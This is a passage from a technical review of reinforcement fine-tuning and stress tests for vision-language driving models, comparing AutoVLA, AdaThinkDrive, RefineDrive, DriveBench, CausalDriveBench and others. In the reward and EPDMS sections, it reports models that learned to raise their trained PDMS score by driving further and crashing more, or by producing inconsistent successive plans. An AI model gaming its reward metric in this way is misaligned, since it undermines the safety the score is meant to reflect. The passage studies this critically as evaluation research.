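Most of these studies use the NAVSIM score, PDMS, as the reward. PDMS covers collisions, leaving the road, time to collision, progress and comfort. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured which of these parts improved in ReCogDrive, a driving model that refines random noise into a path. In three comparisons of the model before and after GRPO, the total score rose by 4.1 to 4.8 points. Staying on the road contributed 2.2 to 2.7 of these points, progress contributed about 1.7, and avoiding collisions contributed between −0.04 and +0.04. The vision-language model stayed frozen throughout, so the gain came from retraining the part that generates the path.

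The scoring formula helps explain this. A safe plan with full marks for time to collision and comfort scores 0.917 if it makes 80% of the reference planner's progress, and 0.958 if it makes 90%. A model that always made 90% but crashed in 4 scenes out of 100 would average 0.920, slightly more than a model that always made 80% and never crashed.

### AutoVLA: fast and slow modes

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement fine-tuning to improve a model's plans and to stop it from reasoning when there was no need. The model builds on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and receives four recent frames from each of three cameras, the route command and the car's own motion. Its vocabulary includes 2,048 extra tokens, each standing for half a second of movement, so ten of them make a five-second trajectory. The version with these tokens had a PDMS of 80.5 and took 4.0 seconds per plan, compared with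 59.2 and 9.3 seconds for a version that wrote its waypoints as ordinary text, as EMMA does.

In its fast mode, the model writes a short fixed sentence stating that the scene needs no reasoning, then the movement tokens. In its slow mode, it first describes the scene, the important objects, what other road users intend and what the car should do. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the training explanations. It received the recorded driving action as a hint, so these explanations, like DriveMind's, were written with the answer already available.

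Zhou and colleagues compared training with and without reasoning on 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 185,000 samples from nuPlan and nuScenes. On nuPlan, reasoning gave no advantage with fewer than 50,000 samples, but the models trained on reasoning performed better as the data grew. On nuScenes, the models trained on actions alone had lower L2 errors and fewer collisions, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's simple scenes. The nuPlan result suggests that some studies with small datasets may have missed a benefit from reasoning. DriveMind, for instance, used 50,000 samples, close to the point where reasoning began to help.

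For reinforcement fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues started from the model trained on all the data with reasoning, and used the reward

$$r = r_{\text{driving}} - \lambda\, r_{\text{length}},$$

where $r_{\text{driving}}$ is the PDMS of the plan and $r_{\text{length}}$ grows with the length of the reasoning. If a fast and a slow answer lead to equally good plans, the fast one earns more. Average run time fell by 66.8% over 500 test scenes, and the NAVSIM scores improved as follows.

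| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total (PDMS) | 80.5 | 89.1 |
| No collision | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| On the road | 92.4 | 95.6 |
| Time to collision | 88.1 | 98.0 |
| Progress | 75.8 | 81.9 |

This is the clearest case of reinforcement fine-tuning making plans safer as well as faster, since the points lost to collisions fell by about half. But the starting supervised model was weak, scoring below camera-based planners from before 2025. Outside researchers have confirmed the final result but not the improvement. Fu and colleagues ran the released model and it scored 89.6. The supervised version was never released, and when they trained their own, it scored only 78.0, so they did not try the reinforcement stage.

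The result is also weak evidence about the value of reasoning. The model reasoned less and drove better after this stage, but it wasn't compared with an action-only model given the same reinforcement training. On Waymo's rare events, Zhou and colleagues found that training with reasoning worked better than training on actions alone, whereas Shi's comparison on the same dataset showed no difference after both versions were trained with GRPO.

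### AdaThinkDrive: when to reason

In *AdaThinkDrive*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the choice between the two modes more directly. They sorted NAVSIM scenes into three levels of difficulty, based on whether the car is close to the edge of the road and whether another road user could affect its decision. Level 1 scenes meet neither criterion, Level 2 scenes meet one, and Level 3 scenes meet both. After supervised fine-tuning, models that never reasoned did better at Level 1, and models that always reasoned did better at Levels 2 and 3. This held for both the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, and it fits the theoretical prediction that reasoning reduces accuracy in easy scenes. In one simple scene, the reasoning model misclassified a distant object as a hazard and planned a path off the road.

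AdaThinkDrive, built on the 8-billion-parameter version, first trains on questions and answers about driving. It then learns from two target answers for every scene, one with reasoning and one without. In the reinforcement stage, the model samples answers in both modes. An extra reward normally favours direct answers for scenes labelled difficulty Level 1 and reasoning for scenes at other levels. For a given scene, it switches to favouring the other mode if that mode has a higher average PDMS, that average exceeds 0.9, and the model chose that mode more often.

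| Model | Supervised only | After reinforcement | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 83.3 | 88.3 | 0.68 |
| Always reasons | 86.2 | 88.9 | 0.86 |
| Chooses when to reason | | 90.3 | 0.74 |

The advantage of always reasoning over never reasoning shrank from 2.9 points to 0.6 after reinforcement fine-tuning. The model that never reasons seems to have learned from the simulator's feedback much of what the model that always reasons had learned from explanations.

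Luo and colleagues attribute the further rise to 90.3 to selective reasoning. AdaThinkDrive did reason selectively, answering directly in 84% of simple scenes (Level 1) and reasoning in 96% of challenging ones (Level 3). But its scores at each level suggest another cause. At Level 1, it scored 90.7 against 88.5 for the model that never reasons, even though it mostly answered directly too. At Level 3, it scored 89.8 against 87.8 for the model that always reasons, even though it nearly always reasoned too. For selective reasoning to explain the Level 3 gap, the 4% of scenes in which AdaThinkDrive answered directly would have had to gain an average of 50 points.

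Better training is a more likely explanation. Training on the driving questions raised AdaThinkDrive's supervised score from 86.2 to 87.5. The always-reasoning model appears to have been trained without them, because its supervised scores match those of the version without the questions on every measure. Selective reasoning did cut planning time by 14% compared with always reasoning.

The most important result for safety comes from a test of the rewards.

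| Training | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 98.9 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 80.6 | 87.5 |
| Reward for PDMS and format | 96.7 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 87.8 | 88.1 |
| Plus reward for the endpoint | 98.3 | 96.6 | 94.5 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Plus reward for the choice of mode | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 84.4 | 90.3 |

When PDMS was the only measure of driving in the reward, the model learned to drive further and crash more. The points lost to collisions rose from 1.1 to 3.3, even though the total score went up. Adding an endpoint reward, which is higher when the model finishes close to where the human driver did, reversed most of the increase in collision losses. But the final model still did slightly worse on collisions than the model before reinforcement fine-tuning.

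### RefineDrive: learning from failed plans

In ordinary GRPO, a bad plan gets a low score but no explanation, and if every sampled plan crashes, the model learns nothing from the scene. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by collecting a model's failures and showing it how to correct each one.

The method starts with Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on human trajectories, and runs it on the training scenes. NAVSIM's simulator flags every plan that causes a collision or leaves the road. A program then produces a diagnosis from the simulator's records. For a collision, the diagnosis gives the time of impact, the type of object, its position relative to the car, and a box marking it in the camera image. If the program can't find the object reliably in the image, it discards the case, because the model would otherwise learn to name things it can't see. For a departure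 from the road, the diagnosis gives the time and the side. Because these facts come from the simulator, the diagnosis can't contain an invented cause, as a language model's explanation of the failure might.

The next step finds the smallest correction. Suppose the model's plan passes the delivery truck but clips its rear corner. The recorded driver may have waited behind the truck, and copying that would teach the model to abandon a manoeuvre that was nearly right. The program therefore searches a bank of human trajectories from the training set, grouped by type of motion. It starts with the group that the failed plan belongs to and tries the closest trajectories first. The distance between two trajectories is

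$$d(\tau_i, \tau_j) = \lVert \phi(\tau_i) - \phi(\tau_j) \rVert_2,$$

where $\phi$ lists the positions and headings along a trajectory on a common scale. The simulator tests each candidate in the scene where the model failed. The program accepts the first one that avoids a collision, stays on the road and keeps a safe time to collision. For the truck, this might be a path that swings out half a metre further.

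The model then trains on these cases. Its input is the scene and its own failed plan, and its target output is the diagnosis followed by the corrected trajectory. After this, GRPO trains it with a reward that puts safety first:

$$R = 2F + (1 - 0.5F)\,S + 0.25\,F P.$$

$F$ is 1 if the plan passes all three safety checks and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a safety score from 0 to 1. It rises with the distance from obstacles and the edge of the road, the time to collision, and how late any violation happens. $P$ is progress. An unsafe plan can earn at most 1 and a safe one at least 2, so no amount of progress can make up for a failed safety check. The table applies this to the four plans from the truck scene, with assumed values of $S$.

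| Plan | $S$ | PDMS | Advantage with PDMS | $R$ | Advantage with $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with room to spare | 0.8 | 0.96 | +1.02 | 2.63 | +1.01 |
| Stop behind the truck | 0.9 | 0.83 | +0.68 | 2.60 | +0.98 |
| Narrowly miss the oncoming car | 0.5 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 0.50 | −0.86 |
| Hit the truck | 0.2 | 0 | −1.58 | 0.20 | −1.13 |

PDMS barely discourages the near miss, but the new reward discourages it strongly and scores stopping almost as high as passing. The model can also learn when every plan crashes, because the new reward gives a later or less severe violation a higher score.

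Sun and colleagues tested the parts separately. Before any reinforcement, the original model scored 87.7. Training it to replace failed plans with the recorded human path raised this to 88.2, and using the smallest correction instead raised it to 88.6. Training on the corrections worked better even though the corrections scored slightly lower than the human paths (95.4 against 95.8), which supports the idea that a correction close to the failed plan is easier to learn from. Training on the corrections without the written diagnosis gave 88.3. These differences are small, and each variant has only one reported score.

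The next table shows the effect of the reward and of the correction stage.

| Training | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original supervised model | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Corrections only | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Corrections, then PDMS reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Corrections, then safety-first reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
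| Safety-first reward only | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |

As in AdaThinkDrive, rewarding PDMS made collisions slightly more common. The safety-first reward avoided this when used after the correction stage, but on its own it produced the worst collision score in the table. So a reward that always ranks safe plans above unsafe ones in training doesn't guarantee safer plans in new scenes.

The full method raised the total score by 4 points, almost all of it from progress and staying on the road. Its main achievement was to increase progress without increasing collisions. The collision score improved by only 0.1 points, or about 12 of the benchmark's 12,146 test scenes, even though collisions were one of the two failures it was meant to correct.

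RefineDrive outputs eight waypoints when driving, without writing a diagnosis or any other reasoning, so its results are evidence about using written explanations in training. Removing the diagnosis from the correction stage lowered the final model's three safety scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points and raised its progress score by 0.3. CoT4AD showed a similar pattern.

### Counterfactual VLA: revising a plan before acting

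*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to check its plan while driving. The model first states its intended manoeuvres with times, such as "keep speed" for the first second and "accelerate" after that. It then writes either "Action:", followed by a trajectory, or "Thinking:", followed by a short criticism, a corrected list of manoeuvres and the trajectory. In one example in the paper, the model plans to keep going, detects a pedestrian who is crossing, and changes its plan to slowing down and waiting.

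The team, mostly Nvidia employees, trained the model on its own mistakes using supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. They ran an earlier version on the training scenes twice, once with its own list of manoeuvres and once with the correct list. If the correct list led to a clearly better trajectory, the manoeuvres were the problem, and they added the scene to a set of about 200,000 examples. A larger model then wrote the criticism, with instructions not to reveal that it had been given the right answer.

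The reported error is 17.6% smaller than that of a model that outputs only trajectories, and there are 20.5% fewer collisions. Some of the improvement comes from having the model name manoeuvres, and some from extra training on the difficult scenes. Peng and colleagues measured these effects separately in models without route information. The errors below are in metres over 6.4 seconds, with six trajectories per scene.

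| Version | Best of six | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory alone | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| Names manoeuvres | 0.84 | 1.62 |
| Same, retrained with the difficult scenes but no criticism | 0.79 | 1.50 |
| Counterfactual VLA, chooses when to criticise | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| Same model, prevented from criticising | 0.79 | 1.49 |
| Same model, forced to criticise every plan | 0.93 | 2.11 |

Retraining on the difficult scenes without criticism produced about two thirds of the improvement over the model that only names manoeuvres. Adding criticism improved the best of six trajectories by a further 3% but made the average error across the six slightly worse. A second round of training lowered that average to 1.50, the same as without criticism. As with Alpamayo-R1, the average is the fairer measure, and on that measure self-criticism had no clear benefit. Peng and colleagues report no collision rate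 for the version without criticism, so it is impossible to tell from their data how much of the safety gain came from reasoning.

Forcing the model to criticise every plan reduced the overlap between its manoeuvres and the correct ones from 91% to 86%, because it changed plans that were already right. When criticism was optional, the model wrote one in 15% of scenes, and the overlap improved by less than one percentage point. Better decisions could still have helped considerably. Giving the simpler model the correct manoeuvres reduced its error from 0.84 to 0.48 metres, so choosing the manoeuvre was a larger problem than drawing the path.

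### ThinkDrive and AutoDrive-R²

Two smaller studies help separate the effect of reinforcement from that of supervised training. In *ThinkDrive*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B on DrivingVQA, the French theory-test questions that Corbière and colleagues collected. The untrained model answered 29.8% correctly. Supervised training with explanations on a fifth of the data raised this to 52.0%, and reinforcement fine-tuning on the rest raised it to 61.6%. Introducing the questions in order of difficulty brought it to 62.4%.

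The rise from 52.0% to 61.6% reflects both the method and four times as much new data. A supervised model that probably saw all the data scored 58.0% and ordinary GRPO 60.3%, so reinforcement added perhaps 2 points and Zhao and colleagues' changes to it about 2 more. One of those changes makes smaller updates on questions where the model's sampled answers disagree, which stabilises training but also means that the model learns less from the cases it is unsure about. Every version used reasoning, so the scores don't show how much reasoning helped, and no version controlled a car.

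In *AutoDrive-R²*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL to observe the scene, calculate the motion, apply traffic rules and then check its own reasoning. They first tried reinforcement learning alone, which produced worse trajectories than supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues found the same with DriveMind.

AutoDrive-R² rewards its model mainly for matching the recorded positions, steering and speed, and the reward has no term for collisions. The 3-billion-parameter version's average L2 error on nuScenes fell from 4.21 to 0.49 metres, but its collision rate only fell from 0.55% to 0.48%. The 7-billion-parameter version had an error of 0.19 metres and a collision rate of 0.07%.

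### From a higher score to a safer car

AutoVLA and AdaThinkDrive trained on PDMS and reported PDMS as their main result. So did *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026), which has a teacher model explain the failures. The test scenes differ from the training scenes, so a higher score shows that the models learned something general. But they may have learned to raise their PDMS in ways that don't improve driving, and only a different measure can reveal this.

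Fu and colleagues used such a measure, the score from NAVSIM's second version (EPDMS), to evaluate models before and after reinforcement fine-tuning. One of the terms added in that version checks whether each plan is consistent with the previous one.

| Model | PDMS | EPDMS | Consistency of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 86.4 → 90.7 | 86.4 → 81.3 | 86.2 → 27.5 |
| Qwen-Drive | 88.0 → 90.5 | 85.8 → 82.0 | 63.7 → 19.7 |
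| NoRD | 76.6 → 85.8 | 76.3 → 84.5 | 81.9 → 80.0 |

ReCogDrive, a larger version of it, and Qwen-Drive all improved on PDMS, the score they were trained on, but got worse on the broader score. Their successive plans stopped agreeing with each other, which PDMS doesn't measure because it scores each plan separately. In a real car, this could mean starting to pass a truck, braking, and starting again. The problem is avoidable, since NoRD improved on both scores and AutoVLA's released model has a consistency of 83.2 even though its reward was PDMS.

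Fu and colleagues also tested models on a set of harder scenes with a second, synthetic stage. NoRD, which started from the lowest score, gained 9.3 points there. The smaller ReCogDrive gained 1.8 and the larger one lost 0.9, both well within the margin of error. A model that clearly improves on ordinary scenes may therefore improve little or not at all on difficult ones.

Two studies tested their models on a different measure from the one they rewarded. On Waymo's dataset, Zhou and colleagues rewarded AutoVLA for staying close to the recorded path but tested it with human ratings, and it still got its best rating after the reinforcement stage. This is better evidence than its PDMS, since the model couldn't have learned to exploit the raters. In *AutoDrive-P³*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested on NAVSIM but rewarded the model for locating objects, predicting their movements and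 staying close to the recorded path. They argue that rewarding only the final plan leaves perception errors uncorrected.

Some published scores are inflated because the evaluator picks the best of several plans using the recorded future, which a car on the road doesn't have. This raises AutoVLA's score from 89.1 to 92.1 and AdaThinkDrive's from 90.3 to 93.0. Much of this inflation comes from tiny differences between plans. Fu and colleagues drew six plans per scene from their own model and found 153 scenes where the best and worst plans' scores differed by at least 50 points. In 143 of those, the two plans were never more than a metre apart.

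NAVSIM's replayed traffic also limits what a model can learn. Suppose the oncoming driver in the truck scene slowed down to let the recorded car through. In the replay, that driver will slow down whatever the model does, even if it pulls out far too late, so the model may learn to rely on other drivers slowing down when they won't. If the recorded car waited, the oncoming car will never give way, and the model may learn to be too cautious. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes reinforcement training on situations where a human had to take over from the software, which should be more relevant than ordinary driving. But each simulated scene lasts only two seconds, and the other road users again follow their recorded paths.

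On the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, AutoVLA had a driving score of 78.8 and a success rate of 57.7%, slightly ahead of ORION. However, that version had only supervised training, so the result doesn't show the effect of reinforcement. The published results for AdaThinkDrive and RefineDrive come only from NAVSIM, which uses recorded driving. MindDrive is one exception to this reliance on recordings, since Fu and colleagues describe it as learning by reinforcement inside the CARLA simulator.

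It is unclear whether training on some failures prevents others. RefineDrive collects only collisions and departures from the road, so it has no examples of running a red light, driving on the wrong side or blocking an ambulance. The extra terms in EPDMS test this indirectly. Sun and colleagues list RefineDrive alongside DriveFine, another driving model scored with the same version of the software. RefineDrive did better at staying on the road (98.2 against 97.3), the only one of these three skills its training targeted, but worse at driving in the correct direction (98.1 against 99.5) and keeping to its lane (94.4 against 97.7). The failure training may not be the cause, because the two models differ in many other ways and the original supervised model has no EPDMS score.

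None of these studies included a direct test, which would mean leaving one type of failure out of training, such as collisions with pedestrians, and then measuring how often the model still failed that way.

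## Stress tests with missing images, degraded images and altered scenes

A driving model can have a high average score and still fail when fog hides the road or a pedestrian steps out. Researchers look for such failures by degrading a finished model's images or changing the scene, then measuring how its answers and driving change. Many models get much of their score from sources other than the images. Fine-tuning often improves answers about ordinary traffic but weakens other abilities, although part of the apparent loss comes from how the tests count answers.

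### Answering questions without usable images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built the DriveBench benchmark from questions about nuScenes scenes. They put the questions to 12 models with clean images, 15 kinds of degraded image, and completely black images. The degraded images simulated problems such as fog, snow, darkness, water on the lens, a dead camera, motion blur and data transmission errors. GPT-3.5 graded each answer from 0 to 100, giving credit for both correctness and explanation.

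The table shows the grades for planning questions, which are about what the car should do, and prediction questions, which are about what other road users will do. DriveLM and Dolphins are driving models, and the other two are general-purpose.

| Model | Planning: clean | Degraded | Black | Prediction: clean | Degraded | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
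| Qwen2-VL 72B | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 49.4 | 43.5 | 5.6 |
| DriveLM | 68.7 | 67.6 | 65.2 | 44.3 | 39.7 | 4.7 |
| Dolphins | 52.9 | 53.8 | 61.0 | 32.7 | 29.9 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o kept 97% of its planning grade without images, and the Dolphins model scored higher with black images than with clean ones. Advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any scene, so it can earn a good grade without an image. People who answered a sample of the multiple-choice questions depended on the images, and their grades fell by about a fifth when the images were degraded.

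The same thing happened when Xie and colleagues counted only correct answers. On multiple-choice questions about how a nearby object was moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with black ones, although random guessing would score 33%. Each question named the camera and the object's position in the picture, which gave clues to the answer. Some answers were also much more common than others, and in the source data 78.6% of those about the car's own next movement were "going straight". The researchers rebalanced the answers, but probably not completely. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the condition of the images, and its larger version still scored exactly 50% with and without images.

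Other models' scores fell far more on these questions. Qwen2-VL 72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and Phi-3 fell from 54.5% to 17.5%. Both final scores are well below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that the models often declined to answer. Declining is the right response to a black image, so a large drop on this test can be a good sign.

Models can often recognise a bad image but rarely mention it unprompted. When DriveBench questions mentioned the problem, such as by referring to "the snowy day", LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. Many models became less certain, and some wrote that they could not tell how an object was moving. A car needs this kind of warning, but DriveBench counts it as a wrong answer.

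Later tests had more mixed results. Mammen and colleagues added glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches to the images given to five newer small models. On the French theory-test questions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points. On questions about identifying and counting objects in nuScenes scenes, glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% and Gemma 4's from 38.0% to 29.8%, so these models were using their images. DriveFusionQA, which had been fine-tuned on driving questions, scored slightly higher with every kind of degraded image.

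Qwen3.5-9B did not become less confident as it became less accurate. With glare, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points, slightly more than its accuracy fell. A car could not rely on the model's confidence to decide when to slow down or hand over control. Gangisetty (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, found a similar problem when models had no image. They either gave confident driving advice or refused inconsistently.

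### Driving without images

A model could answer questions badly and still use its cameras to steer. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested this with Impromptu-VLA, a driving model with 3 billion parameters. It receives one front image and text describing the car's current motion and its history over the last three seconds. The researchers changed only the images, and only during testing.

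They measured the L2 error on nuScenes recordings, then ran the model in closed loop on NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator that stages dangerous encounters, such as a stationary vehicle in the car's path. The NeuroNCAP score runs from 0 to 5 and is higher when the car avoids a collision or hits the obstacle more slowly. The visual tokens in the table are the pieces into which the model divides an image.

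| Image input | nuScenes error | NeuroNCAP score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.311 m | 1.56 | 76.6% |
| Replaced by random noise | 0.323 m | 1.47 | 73.7% |
| Removed | 0.333 m | 1.33 | 79.3% |
| Resolution cut by 75% | 0.318 m | 1.13 | 83.9% |
| Resolution cut by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.07 | 85.0% |
| Half of the visual tokens dropped at random | 0.319 m | 1.36 | 81.0% |
| 90% of the visual tokens dropped at random | 0.322 m | 1.40 | 78.8% |
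| Large blocks of visual tokens shuffled | 0.325 m | 1.68 | 73.1% |

Removing the image raised the open-loop error, measured on recordings, by 2 centimetres (7.1%) but lowered the closed-loop score by 14.6%. In one scenario with a stationary vehicle ahead, the model braked with the image but drove on without it. This supports the view that open-loop tests understate how much a driving model needs images. DriveMind's short simulations, in which a model without images matched the full one, had the same weakness.

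The closed-loop result is still weak evidence that the model used its images well. The model collided in more than three quarters of the scenarios with normal images, and removing the images raised that rate by less than 3 percentage points. The high starting rate also left much less room for an increase than if the model had avoided most collisions with normal images.

Low-resolution images did more harm than no images. He and colleagues conclude that the model needs enough detail to form a meaningful picture of the scene before it plans. A blurred image may also mislead the model, while a missing one may let it continue cautiously or as before. Some of the differences may be due to chance. Dropping 90% of the visual tokens did no more harm than dropping half, and shuffling large blocks raised the score by 8%, which the researchers suggest could reflect more cautious driving. They ran each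 scenario 30 times but report no margins of error, and they tested only one model.

A model that relies on text about the car's motion also needs that text to be right. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested general-purpose models on classifying the car's speed from images, with a text hint about the speed. A correct hint helped every model, but the models tested with a false hint did worse than random guessing because they copied it without checking it against the images. Song and colleagues got a similar result in a test with false velocities.

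### CausalDriveBench: which objects matter

Removing an image tests whether a model's decisions depend on it, but not whether the model interprets the scene correctly. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify which objects affect the car and predict what would happen if those objects changed.

Their example is a car approaching a junction with a green light overhead, a pedestrian by the crossing and a parked car on the right. All three are visible, but they have different roles. An object is "active" if removing it during the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is "dormant" if it has no effect now but could have one after a single realistic movement of its own within half a second. Any other visible object is a "distractor". Questions about this scene might look like this:

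| Object | Role | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Active | You drove on. Would you have done so if the light had been red? | No |
| Pedestrian | Dormant | If the pedestrian stepped into the road, would you need to brake? | Yes |
| Parked car | Distractor | If the parked car were removed, would you drive differently? | No |

Some questions require the model to follow a chain of causes. For example, a driver may be stopped at a red light behind another car. Removing only that car would not let the driver go, because the light would still be red. If the light turned green, the car in front would move off too, clearing the road.

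The benchmark has 7,285 such questions about nuScenes scenes. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a diagram of causes for each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the diagrams, mostly by reclassifying a supposed cause as a distractor. A later check of 365 questions found three wrong answers. The labels therefore seem reliable, although reviewers agreed less often about dormant objects than about the other two kinds.

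Ten driving models and three general-purpose models took the test. Since 83.3% of the questions are yes-or-no and the rest have four options, random guessing would score

$$0.833 \times 50\% + 0.167 \times 25\% = 45.8\%.$$

Nvidia's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, at 70.6%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA scored highest among the driving models, at 69.3%. Four driving models scored below chance, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9%.

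### Altered scenes and altered paths

CausalDriveBench also has 1,000 altered scenes in which the tested model must plan a path. The images stay the same, and the prompt describes the change, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing. No recording shows what a human would have done, so a language model drew a reference path for each altered scene, and software checked it for collisions and impossible movements. A final check rejected 177 of the 1,177 candidates.

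Most models adapted poorly to the altered scenes. ReCogDrive kept almost the same path in 89.0% of them, and ORION did so in 98.7%. WiseAD did best, changing its path in the right direction in 48.7% of cases, but it answered only 39.4% of the questions correctly.

Chembu and colleagues describe six other models, including ReCogDrive, as swerving wildly, because their errors were 1.5 to 4.5 times larger in altered scenes than in the original ones. But this contradicts the finding that ReCogDrive's path rarely changed. If a model predicts the original path accurately and then ignores a pedestrian who has supposedly stepped out, its error rises sharply because the reference path now stops. A high ratio between the two errors can therefore result from either swerving or continuing on the original path.

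A plan that ignores the change is also hard to interpret. The prompt mentions a pedestrian on the crossing while the cameras show an empty one, and a driving model should arguably rely on its cameras. In 791 of the 1,000 cases, the model also has to plan a path for a moment in the past, which is not a normal driving task. The test shows that these models can't plan for a scene described in words, but not that they would ignore a pedestrian visible to the cameras.

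Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with path error in the original scenes (about −0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, a correlation of −0.1 is compatible with a true value between about −0.6 and 0.5. The general-purpose models had also never learned to write paths for a car, which would weaken the correlation even if understanding does help models trained to drive. The result is good evidence that neither score can replace the other, but weaker evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

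### Whether fine-tuning damages causal understanding

Chembu and colleagues conclude that training for driving weakens causal reasoning, and that how much it does so depends on the choice of reward. Their main evidence is a comparison of four driving models with general-purpose models from the same families. The table also shows the average grade, from 0 to 2, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o gave each model's explanations.

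| General model | Driving model | Correct answers | Change (points) | Explanation grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenREAD | 66.0% → 63.8% | −2.3 | 1.35 → 1.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | UniDrive-VLA | 66.0% → 54.9% | −11.2 | 1.35 → 1.12 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | ReCogDrive | 62.9% → 54.3% | −8.7 | 1.19 → 1.25 |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | Alpamayo-1.5 | 70.6% → 36.9% | −33.7 | 1.19 → 0.71 |

All four driving models did worse, but this may be partly because of how they answered the questions, not how well they understood them. The scoring software looked for "yes", "no" or a letter from A to D, and marked any answer it couldn't parse as wrong. ORION, for example, scored 0% on multiple-choice questions but had the fourth-best score on yes-or-no questions, 68.7%. Chembu and colleagues attribute the zero to the answer format.

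If a share $u$ of a model's answers are unreadable and a share $a$ of the rest are right, its score is $(1-u)a$. Unreadable answers alone could explain the three smaller losses if they made up between 3% and 17% of all answers. To explain Alpamayo's loss, they would have to make up 48%. The paper doesn't report how many answers were unreadable.

Another study, by Mammen and colleagues, gives some support to this explanation. Alpamayo-1.5 scored lowest of five models on the French theory questions, which required an exact choice of options, but highest, at 50.0%, on the nuScenes questions, where GPT-4 could accept a correct answer in any wording. The two sets of questions also differ in subject, so format may not be the only reason.

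Models' habits of answering "yes" or "no" also distort the scores. The correct answer to questions about distractors is usually "no". On one type of these questions, ORION scored 94% and SimLingo, another driving model, scored 14%. On a type about two simultaneous causes, ORION scored 12% and SimLingo scored 72%. If ORION usually answers "no" and SimLingo usually answers "yes", they would produce this pattern without any difference in understanding.

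Alpamayo probably did lose some real ability, since its explanations also got much lower grades. Its internal activity was also much less varied. In the last ten layers of Cosmos-Reason-2, activity varied along roughly 43 to 58 independent directions on most kinds of question, compared with 1.4 to 3.7 in Alpamayo. OpenREAD had no such collapse, so training for driving doesn't always cause one. ReCogDrive's explanations got slightly better grades than its general-purpose counterpart's, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of understanding.

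The comparison is also uncontrolled, because ReCogDrive builds on InternVL3 but the researchers compared it with the newer InternVL-3.5. Part of the gap may therefore reflect improvements between the two versions.

The explanation based on rewards rests on only three models. Alpamayo, whose reward included agreement between its reasoning and its path, lost the most, and OpenREAD, whose reward included correct answers to open-ended questions, lost the least. ReCogDrive's language model received no reinforcement training, so its loss must have another cause. The models also differ in their data, design and supervised training, and many of those differences could explain the ranking equally well. Rewarding correct answers may well preserve the ability to answer questions, but the study can't establish this because, as Chembu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix, they retrained no model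 with a different reward.

### What fine-tuning gains and what it costs

Testing the same model before and after fine-tuning measures lost ability more directly. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, did this with 1,000 images of rare scenes. They gave each object or condition in their data a rarity score, approximately $\log(N/n)$ for something that appears in $n$ of $N$ images. They added the scores for each image, adjusted for the number of objects, and checked the highest-ranked images by hand.

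One set of questions covered traffic situations and driving decisions. In another task, the model had to point out the important objects in a scene without hints. It scored 1 point for each object it described clearly, 0.5 for a vague description and 0 for an omission. The table gives the scores for both tasks out of 100, before and after training.

| Original model | Training for driving | Traffic questions | Important objects |
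|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | ReCogDrive | 42.4 → 45.5 | 55.2 → 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Impromptu-VLA | 31.0 → 46.3 | 47.7 → 32.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | LoRA | 35.9 → 47.0 | 43.3 → 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | All weights | 28.7 → 35.4 | 36.8 → 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LoRA | 28.7 → 22.3 | 36.8 → 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Drive Expert Adapter | 28.7 → 41.0 | 36.8 → 29.0 |

In this table, fine-tuning usually improved the answers about traffic, but every fine-tuned model mentioned fewer important objects than its original version. ReCogDrive missed kerbs and rocks that its original model had recognised. This loss is serious because developers chose vision-language models partly for their ability to recognise unusual objects.

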